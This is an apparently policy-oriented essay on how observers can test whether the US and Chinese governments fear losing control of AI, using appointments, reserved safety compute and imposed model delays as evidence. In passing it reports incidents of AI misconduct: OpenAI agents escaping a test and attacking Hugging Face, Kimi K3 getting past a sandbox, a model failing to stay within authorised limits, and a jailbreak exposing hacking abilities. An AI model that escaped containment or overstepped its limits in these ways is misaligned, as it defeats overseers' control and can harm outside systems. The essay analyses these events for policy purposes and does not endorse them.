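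Other ministries also handle parts of AI policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology helps to write technical standards for an industry it is also supposed to promote. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research ethics. Chen Yixin's Ministry of State Security has investigators and a powerful minister, but it deals mainly with espionage and subversion. No single official in Beijing seems to be responsible for the risk of losing control of AI, so foreigners can learn little from any one official's promotion or dismissal.

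If China's leadership moved a researcher from Yao's circle into the regulator, with power to inspect models inside companies and hold them back, the appointment would stand out because it would give the country's strongest authority over AI to someone among those who are worried and best informed. An equivalent American step would be to give someone like Christiano a veto over model releases.

### Britain's recruits

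In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Two months earlier he had published an essay in the Financial Times arguing for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". The taskforce had £100 million, about ten times what its American counterpart started with. It recruited senior researchers from the leading developers, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

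Britain did better than either China or the United States on budget and technical background, but not on power, because the institute relied on developers' consent to test their models. Britain also risked less harm to its own companies by hiring people who feared losing control of AI, because most of the companies that such officials might want to slow were American.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, four months before Washington renamed its own. The British institute was still paying people to work on loss of control. That July it announced a £15 million project on alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Foreigners who looked only at the new names could easily have concluded that both governments had stopped worrying about runaway AI.

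### Who went to the talks

When China and the United States discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026, economic officials led both delegations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* also mentions Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short report mostly about trade, mentions AI in its last sentence. The Chinese commerce ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

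In Geneva in 2024, by contrast, officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by a department head from the Chinese foreign ministry. By 2026, officials several ranks higher who were not diplomats were handling the subject. No AI safety specialist on either side appears in the accounts of the New York meeting, though delegations at this level usually bring staff the press never hears about.

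A suspicious American would see Beijing's choice of a trade negotiator as a sign that it wants to exchange talk of AI dangers for looser chip controls. Greer, however, said that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion. He and Bessent may also have been given the subject because they already had a working channel when few others existed.

For the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty lists Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Bessent, Lutnick, Greer and two others on the American side, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, the senior Party official Cai Qi and He Lifeng on the Chinese side. Neither Clayton nor Chen Yixin is on the list, but the meeting covered the whole relationship, so their absence is weak evidence about AI. Bessent presented the results on AI afterwards. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions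 should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The next round of the dialogue should be a better test. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November, again prepared it through the trade mechanism, and discussed who would take part. Treasury officials and trade negotiators can agree to exchange methods for testing advanced models, as Bessent hoped to do, but only professional model testers can carry out the exchange. A government whose professed fear is insincere might hesitate to let its testers answer a rival's detailed questions.

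The same applies to the channel for AI incidents. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said one of the real questions was "who sits at each end". Paul Triolo told VOA that the technical staff could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators. If both governments staffed the channel with engineers who had access to the developers' logs and permission to contact a minister at any hour, it would be better evidence of fear than another meeting between the delegations' leaders.

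### Loyalty, faction and reversal

Leaders also use appointments to reward loyalty and settle disputes between factions, as Stalin may have done in 1939. How much this weakens an appointment as evidence of fear depends partly on how common the fear is among the people a leader trusts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader who fears losing control of AI would give an important post to someone with the same fear 60% of the time. A leader who cares only about loyalty picks from the trusted candidates regardless of their views on AI. If one in twenty of them has the fear, he appoints such a person 5% of the time, so the fearful leader is 12 times as likely to make that appointment. If one in three has it, the fearful leader is less than twice as likely to do so.

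Worry about AI became more common in Washington during 2026, so appointing a worried official there probably reveals less about the president than it would have two years earlier. Outsiders often can't tell how common the fear is among senior officials in China, so they can't work out the ratio confidently. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a leader picks a worried candidate to deceive, in which case he would have good reason to choose a weak post.

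Leaders can also undo an appointment quickly. Trump could replace Clayton with a social media post, and Xi has removed foreign and defence ministers within months of appointing them. Stalin brought Litvinov back in late 1941, sending him to Washington as ambassador when the Soviet Union needed American help against Germany.

An appointment is therefore better evidence after the official has used her powers than when the leader announces it. If she holds back a model that a national champion badly wants to release, and a year later still has her job, her staff and her access to the leader, rivalry and patronage are much less convincing explanations for why she was chosen.

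## Computing power reserved for safety

Officials responsible for keeping AI under control need chips to test models, and developers want the same chips to train stronger models and serve customers. A finance ministry can often find extra money for safety without taking any from AI companies, but when chips are scarce, reserving computing power for safety usually leaves less for someone else.

Advanced chips were scarce throughout 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of a one-year lease on an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Short-notice rentals had sold out for every type of chip, and customers who had capacity would not give it up. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100's rental price rose 22% in the month to early September because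 companies couldn't get enough newer chips, although older chips normally get cheaper as newer ones appear.

A reserve is mostly an installment cost, since the government gives up other uses of the chips each month. The government can also end the reserve at any time and return the chips to developers the same day.

### What a 5% reserve costs

If a country's leading laboratory has 100,000 chips and its government reserves 5% of them for safety, the reserve provides 43.8 million chip-hours a year. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, the reserve would cost between $120 million and $155 million a year. The lower price is close to the $2.80 that SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index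 methodology* gives for March.

Meta reported that training the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, took 30.84 million H100 hours. That would cost about $85 million at the October rental price, and the reserve would cover about 1.4 such runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported only 2.8 million hours for its V3 model in December 2024, using a version of the chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The reserve would cover nearly 16 of those runs. Neither figure includes earlier experiments, and both models are now old. If a leading run in 2026 needs ten times as many hours as Meta's did, the reserve would cover about a seventh of it.

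These prices hold only if the laboratory can rent 5,000 more chips to replace the ones it gave up. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and a Chinese laboratory may find none to rent. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* reports that in September 2026 a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for a single H100 machine and found no supplier. Annual leases in eastern China were then quoted at 87,000 yuan.

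When a laboratory can't replace its chips, the reserve costs whatever the lost work was worth. If each hour was worth $10 to the laboratory, the same 43.8 million hours would cost $438 million. The true cost is probably lower, because managers would cancel their least valuable projects first.

The loss can also be measured in time. Giving up 5% of the chips for a year is roughly equivalent to closing the data centre for 18 days. In the earlier model of delay, a government feigning fear lost 3 for every month of delay and gained 12 if its rival believed it. It would lose only about 1.8 from an 18-day delay, so it would be willing to announce a 5% reserve. It would refuse only if the reserve had to exceed a third of its chips.

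If scarcity raises the harm of a lost month from 3 to 9, a government feigning fear would refuse to reserve more than about 11%. A fearful government, which also values the added safety at 2 a month, would reserve up to about 14%. A 12% reserve would therefore be convincing evidence of fear in the country short of chips, but almost no evidence of it in the one with plenty.

However, an observer shouldn't always give China more credit for reserving the same share. If being believed would get export controls loosened, a Chinese government short of chips also has more to gain from pretending. The credit should also depend on which chips it reserves. Setting aside processors that developers avoid would be a small sacrifice, but Huawei's 910C machines were in demand in September, when Shanghai Metals Market recorded a quote of 66,000 yuan a month.

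### From pledge to use

Four different amounts can be called "safety compute". The table traces the 43.8 million hours through each of them. The numbers after the first row are invented.

| Amount | What it measures | Chip-hours in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | What leaders promised | 43.8 million |
| Allocation | What managers assigned to safety teams | 20 million |
| Actual use | What those teams ran | 12 million |
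| Safety-only use | What they ran on work with little other purpose | 2 million |

A team may use less than its allocation because it has too few engineers, or because the chips arrive in blocks too small for a large experiment.

The best-documented gap between the computing power pledged to safety and the amount used comes from a company, OpenAI. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

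*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its allocations every quarter and gave the team far less than that, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. OODA Loop summarises a similar account from one team member, who may have been among Kahn's sources.

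The pledge was also hard to break. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips, 20% would be 175 million chip-hours a year and 5% would be 44 million. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. The promise also covered only the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's computing power as it bought more. And since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to the problem, it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge.

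Five of the sources said access to chips got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said access had been a problem from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. A government's safety allocation could likewise depend on one well-connected official.

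This case involves a company, so it isn't evidence of what the American government fears. It also doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders were pretending in 2023. They may have meant the pledge and then put products first when they had to choose. A sincere government's pledge might fail in the same way.

### What governments have reserved

Britain has published the most about the computing power it reserves for AI safety. In 2023, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute was to have priority access to new national AI computers. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) went further, guaranteeing the institute a dedicated track on them and letting it decide which of its projects would use the time. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and says it has priority access to more than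 £1.5 billion of compute. But the £1.5 billion is the value of machines it shares with other users, and its own share and chip-hours do not seem to be public.

The size of the machines sets an upper limit on the reserve. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, lists about 5,448 Nvidia chips for Isambard-AI in Bristol and about 1,024 Intel chips for Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI, Britain's flagship, could provide at most 47.7 million chip-hours a year, and the 5% reserve in the example would use nearly all of them. Five per cent of Isambard-AI's own capacity is only 2.4 million chip-hours.

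Other users would notice if the institute took many GPU hours. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups asked for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months. That is more than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The largest award in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a competition open to researchers and developers, is 1.4 million GPU hours.

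The UK government has published one sum for safety compute alone, up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits for outside researchers who work on alignment. The full amount would buy a little over 2 million chip-hours at the October rental price.

American spending is harder to trace. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation launched a pilot that gave researchers time on public and donated computers. In its first call for proposals, the foundation sought work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, a phrase broad enough to include privacy and bias. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Five per cent of Solstice would provide 43.8 million chip-hours a year, on chips much faster than the H100, but the department presented Solstice as a machine for science.

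The Commerce Department's testing centre also needs compute. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) counted only three published assessments of Chinese models by June 2026 and urged the Department of Energy to set up a classified programme to test more of them. Such a programme could use a lot of government compute, but fear of China, rather than of losing control of AI, would be enough to explain it. There seems to be no public total for American compute reserved for safety, though budget documents and contracts may contain partial figures.

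Chinese figures mostly describe the total supply of computing power. A national plan from October 2023 aimed for more than 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Several cities issue vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for renting chips. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, has a machine with 4,096 older Huawei chips, which could provide about 36 million chip-hours a year. Its long-time director, Gao Wen, told the Hong Kong forum that fears should not restrict development.

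In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, also backed by the state, published tests of whether leading models deceive people or copy themselves. At least one Chinese state laboratory therefore uses chips to study how people could lose control of AI. But testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so the laboratory may have taken very little compute away from other work. China does not appear to have published a total for safety compute either.

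### Research that also serves products and censors

Even if a government published the chip-hours it reserves for safety, a sceptic could object that most safety research has other uses. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, which makes them more helpful to customers. The same method can teach them to refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use millions of chip-hours to make models obey even if no one there worried about losing control.

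Remler takes this objection furthest, arguing that China's rules on AI are an instrument of political control rather than safety in the Western sense. He notes that the 2025 safety framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. This is a good reason to distrust the word "safety" in a Chinese budget. But the same framework warns of AI escaping human control, so compute used under it could serve either purpose, and an observer has to find out what the chips were running.

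| Work | Other reasons to do it | Strength as evidence of fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Customers want it, and so do censors | Weak |
| Studying a model's internal workings | Engineers can find faults, and censors might find and suppress a topic | Weak to moderate |
| Training a misaligned model on purpose, to see whether tests catch it | It could help to find models that a foreign spy has sabotaged | Moderate to strong |
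| Testing whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown | It helps a little against malicious software | Strong |
| Guarding a model on the assumption that it may work against its operators | Companies may want to protect valuable data from unreliable agents | Strong |

OpenAI planned to deliberately train misaligned models, and kept the Superalignment team's work separate from efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Britain's AI Security Institute studies how to control systems that are "somewhat misaligned" and whether they can copy themselves or evade control. It also studies cyberattacks and manipulation, so its total compute would overstate how much Britain devotes to the risk of losing control of AI.

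The safety work that reveals most about a government's fear may be cheap. The 2 million safety-only hours in the earlier table would cost about $5.5 million at the October price, which a government feigning fear could easily afford. But it would have little reason to run such tests in secret. If a rival accidentally discovered secret tests, they would, like RYaN, be better evidence that the fear existed than of how strong it was. To judge its strength, the rival would want to see the government move more chips to these tests while developers complained of a shortage.

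### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has. Satellite images show the size of a data centre, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Customs records and company accounts help in estimating the number of chips, though smuggling makes the estimate less accurate for China.

Outside observers can't see what the chips are doing. An H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a reserve of 5,000 would use about 7 megawatts in a data centre that uses 140. Satellite images can't show whether that power is going to safety tests or training. If the reserve had its own building, they might at least show that the chips were idle. Testers also often query a model that runs on its developer's machines, in which case the government's own data centres would show almost no sign of the tests.

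Inspectors who were allowed inside could do better by counting the chips and reading the logs of which team ran each job. A government that installed the accounting tools CSET recommends could also report use continuously. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that inspectors could rerun parts of the training and check that a developer had described it honestly. But he designed the scheme to catch forbidden training runs. A government could still fill its reserve by running the same harmless test ten thousand times, without falsifying any logs.

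To show that it was doing useful safety work with the reserved computing power, a government would have to let inspectors see the tests and their results. These might reveal how its best models fail, which could help a rival's hackers. Two governments that both feared losing control of AI could refuse inspections for that reason.

Domestic institutions can sometimes find out what foreign inspectors can't. A British minister answered a question in Parliament about the size of Isambard-AI and Dawn, and a member could likewise ask how many hours the AI Security Institute used last year. Congress can put similar questions to American agencies, though the answers may be classified. The shortfall at OpenAI became public because employees and others close to the team talked, despite fearing for their jobs and company shares. An engineer at a Chinese state laboratory, or one with an American security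 clearance, might go to prison for the same disclosure.

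## Delays imposed on national champions

A government can hide a reserve of chips more easily than a delay, because customers notice when a new model fails to arrive. The reason for a delay is much harder to see, so a foreign analyst could mistake a delay caused by the United States for caution in Beijing. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its target date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. Reuters' sources, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, blamed American developers' improved ability to block distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. They said a new US rule on overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, may need more than a year between major releases instead of six months if it loses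 all its overseas computing power, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

### What to ask about a delay

An observer first has to establish whether the government ordered the delay, and at what level. A regulator with a backlog can hold up a product for months without any minister knowing. A delay ordered by the cabinet or the leader is better evidence of what the government fears.

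How much a delay matters depends on how long the product takes to build or replace. A two-month delay is a third of the usual gap between Moonshot's major releases, but it hardly matters for a power station that takes five years to build.

How much a delay harms the country depends on where customers go. If a government delays one developer, that developer's customers may move to another domestic one, and the country loses little. Delaying every domestic developer benefits foreign rivals, so a government needs a stronger reason to do it.

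Officials may lie about why they ordered a delay, but they have to tell the company what would end it. They probably fear losing control of the model if they want proof that engineers can shut it down, but not if they want different answers about politics.

An unannounced delay is better evidence that a government fears losing control of AI than an announced one, because it can't impress foreign governments that don't know about it. But an announced delay can still be convincing if the sacrifice it requires and the conditions attached to it are in proportion to the danger.

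### China after Fukushima

China's response to the Fukushima disaster suggests how Beijing behaves when it takes a technological danger seriously. On 16 March 2011, five days after a tsunami struck the Japanese nuclear plant, China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that it would "temporarily suspend approval of nuclear power projects". The Electricity Forum's *China freezes nuclear approval process* notes that China then had by far the world's largest nuclear expansion under way.

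The conditions for ending the freeze addressed the danger that had prompted it. According to the Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* (2012), the government said it would first inspect every nuclear facility, tighten its approval process, adopt a national safety plan and revise its long-term targets. It lifted the freeze on 24 October 2012, after 19 months.

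Even then, the industry had to scale back its plans. Lan's *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (2012) reported that energy officials had talked of as many as 40 projects between 2011 and 2015, and that at least seven inland provinces had applied to host plants. The State Council now allowed only a small number by 2015, all on the coast. They also had to be third-generation designs, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*. NRDC's *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards* explains that before the accident, China had been on course to reach its 2020 target of 40 gigawatts five years early. It had about 27 gigawatts at the end of 2015, though ordinary construction delays account for some of the shortfall.

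There seems to be no official figure for the cost of the freeze, but it can be roughly estimated. At a rate of forty projects in five years, about 13 would have been approved in 19 months. If each was for a one-gigawatt reactor that would have sold $500 million of electricity a year, delaying them all by 19 months put off about $10 billion in sales. The real loss was smaller, because the builders also put off their spending.

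The government also needed to calm its own public. At the same meeting, the State Council told people they had nothing to fear from radiation drifting over from Japan. But reassurance alone would hardly have required a 19-month freeze and an inspection of every plant. A loss of interest in nuclear power doesn't explain the freeze either, because by September 2026 China had 65 reactors, the second-largest fleet in the world.

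The comparison with AI is limited because the accident had already happened, in full view, and no rival could gain a decisive advantage by building reactors faster. A 19-month freeze on AI would also be too much to expect, since it would span about three generations of models. A fairer equivalent would be a two-month halt to all frontier releases, with inspections of the laboratories, because 19 months is roughly a third of the time it takes to build a reactor and two months is a third of a six-month release cycle.

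### The Ant Group share sale

Beijing has also imposed enormous costs on a champion for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In November 2020, Ant Group, the financial technology company founded by Jack Ma, was about to raise roughly $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share sale in history. In late October, Ma had publicly criticised China's financial regulators. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong part. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision himself.

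Regulators had a plausible financial worry, because Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while other lenders carried most of the risk. Many observers thought the Party also wanted to discipline Ma, a powerful businessman. In the following years, regulators made Ant restructure and hold more capital, and Ma gave up control of the company. In 2023, regulators fined Ant about $1 billion.

Beijing has held up products for lesser reasons too. In 2018 it stopped approving new video games for about nine months, which hurt Tencent, one of China's most valuable companies. Officials were worried about addiction and unsuitable content.

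Beijing is willing to delay its national champions over games, so a delay of several months to a Chinese AI model is weak evidence that it fears losing control of AI. The conditions for ending a delay are better evidence of what a government fears. Nuclear companies had to satisfy safety inspectors, while Ant had to satisfy financial regulators.

### Chinese AI

The clearest government-imposed delay in Chinese AI came in 2023. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that companies held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products once the rules took effect in August. Baidu, for example, presented its Ernie Bot in March but opened it to the public only on 31 August.

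The regulator held back the whole industry for five months, which was a long time in a new market. But the companies were partly protected from foreign competition, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China.

The approval process was mostly about what chatbots say. A technical standard from early 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and listed 31 risks to test for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Most of the others were discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. The standard also advised watching for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but neither was among the 31 risks. Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that gives a likely reason for Beijing's strictness: chatbots' answers could lead people to question Party rule. The 2023 delay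 is therefore good evidence that Beijing fears for its political control, but almost no evidence that it fears losing control of AI.

Later Chinese rules come closer to addressing that danger. China is drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real systems. If the standard made developers prove that they could contain an agent before releasing it, any resulting delay would be much better evidence of fear than the 2023 delay. Other work has more ordinary aims. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact).

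No public report seems to show Beijing holding back a model in 2025 or 2026 because it feared losing control of it. The best-known delay of 2025 was DeepSeek's. In August, the Financial Times reported that the company had postponed a model after trying to train it on Huawei chips, which the authorities had encouraged it to use. Beijing may have contributed to that delay, but its aim was to depend less on American chips.

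Developers may also have run safety tests or held back models without telling anyone. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those 31 models had results available at or before launch. Beijing did not make publication a condition of release, but these figures don't show what it asked for in private.

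In October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on the country's most advanced models and told exporters to start registering immediately. A spokesperson said the controls were partly meant to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft covers models above any of several thresholds, including two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The controls could be expensive for Chinese developers that want foreign customers.

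China's proposed controls on frontier models would restrict what leaves the country, but a model that nobody can control is dangerous at home too. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) concludes that the controls mainly protect intellectual property. It also points out that they exempt technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to rush out new models before the rules become final. A government that feared losing control of those models would presumably want to avoid such a rush.

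The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026, in an article carried by Mint (2026), that Beijing was not going to slow down. Alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos, the Chinese government pushed domestic companies to match it, and Z.AI said in August that it had. Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie had told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, an effort called the "Touch High Project". He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions.

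Beijing's reaction to Mythos suggests it was more afraid of American hacking than of losing control of a Chinese model. Some Chinese engineers told the Journal that the existential threat felt distant because their models were still behind. A government that agreed could sincerely fear that it will one day lose control of AI and still see no reason to delay a model now.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

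The most dramatic American delay lasted 18 days. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, and gave a limited group access to a stronger one, Mythos 5. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to S&P Global (2026).

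Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and thought the weaknesses exposed were minor and could also be found by other public models. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon and other testers had used the jailbreak to reach the stronger model's full hacking abilities. They also accused Anthropic of brushing off their concerns, which a source close to the company denied.

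Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Other departments had not formally reviewed it.

All of these explanations concern people who might misuse the models. The order makes this clearer, because it left Americans free to use them. A government that feared a model would escape human control would have had no reason to exempt Americans.

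Anthropic was also an unusual national champion. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the defence secretary had labelled it a supply chain risk in March, a term the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. A judge later paused the designation. Officials already at odds with Anthropic may have been less concerned about its losses than about a competitor's. But the feud can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after a similar government request, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

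The administration soon found the suspension hard to sustain. International Business Times' *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors warned it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, saying that the government's work with Anthropic would strengthen American leadership in AI. Neither side described any technical changes, so outsiders can't tell what Anthropic had to fix.

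| Delay | Who ordered it | Length | What would end it | Most likely fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese nuclear approvals, 2011 | State Council | 19 months | Inspections and a national safety plan | A nuclear accident |
| Ant Group share sale, 2020 | Shanghai exchange and regulators, reportedly on Xi's decision | No new sale by the end of 2023 | More capital and a new company structure | Financial risk and a rival centre of power |
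| Chinese chatbots, 2023 | Internet regulator | About five months | Final rules, then tests mostly of content | Loss of political control |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Commerce secretary | 18 days | Talks with the government, details unknown | Hacking with American models |

### When models did escape

Two incidents later that summer were closer to a real loss of control and are a fairer test of both governments. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. In August, researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

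The American government had stopped Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak, but it announced no comparable order to OpenAI after the breakout. The Chinese government announced no order to Moonshot either.

This is some evidence that neither government was very afraid of losing control of AI, but it is weaker than it first seems. The American government acted against Anthropic under export law, which gives it little power over a model that is still inside an American laboratory. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the government's legal authority was unsettled even for Fable 5. Moonshot had already released Kimi K3 in July. If outsiders had downloaded its weights, the files that let anyone run the model, Beijing could no longer recall it. Either government may also have given private instructions. Beijing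 at least noticed the problem, since Wang Lihong warned about sandboxes soon after the report on Kimi K3.

### American release policy

Ten days before the Fable 5 order, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a marked change from his hands-off approach. It began the loose federal framework that the administration came to support that summer. Developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The executive order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence.

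The scheme looks voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order. Still, a month's delay is short enough that even a government with no fear of losing control of AI could accept it.

The scheme is also aimed at hacking. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models it covers. A model that was poor at hacking but good at resisting shutdown might therefore never qualify for review. The White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported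 that it still had not published them in September.

A review can delay a dangerous model only if the testers find the danger. The Commerce Department's testing centre still gets $10 million a year and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A government that expected this centre to catch models that hide their abilities would probably fund it better.

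The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, comes closer to addressing loss of control over AI but has less force. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls are meant to cover models during training as well as after release, and to stop them from hacking or gaining unauthorized access to systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

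On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would have a team and an auditor by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). One aim is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A government worried only about human hackers would have less reason to ask for this. But the Accord is voluntary, and none of these milestones requires a company to hold back a model that fails a test.

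Shortly before the signing, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Los Angeles Times reported that he had repeatedly rejected calls for a slowdown that month because he thought regulation would cede ground to China. This doesn't show that he had no fear of losing control of AI, since a president who feared it might say the same if he was more afraid of coming second.

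### Pauses the companies chose

Companies imposed the longest American halts of 2026 that clearly concerned AI escaping control. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic halted some tests and higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause in training its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

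OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time in a close race when they paused, which is evidence that their managers were worried, though both companies also had reputations to protect and legal liability to limit. The pauses are evidence about the American government only if it required, rewarded or protected them. It could have ordered them, given contracts to companies that stop after an incident, or let competitors agree on a joint pause without breaking antitrust law. There is no public sign that the Trump administration did any of these things. The same test would apply in China if Z.AI or Moonshot paused.

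### What a frightened government could offer

A government may fear losing control of AI and still refuse to delay its companies unilaterally, because its rival would gain. This is a serious objection to using delays as a test of that fear, and the difference between Fukushima and AI strengthens it. But such a government could offer a conditional pause, agreeing to stop certain work on a fixed date if its rival does the same and both allow inspections.

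Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that Washington should press for something similar, with each country monitoring the other to make sure that neither builds AI that improves itself. Top American officials doubt that verification is possible, but it might be easier here than for safety compute, because inspectors would be looking for large forbidden training runs, which Shavit's proposal was designed to detect.

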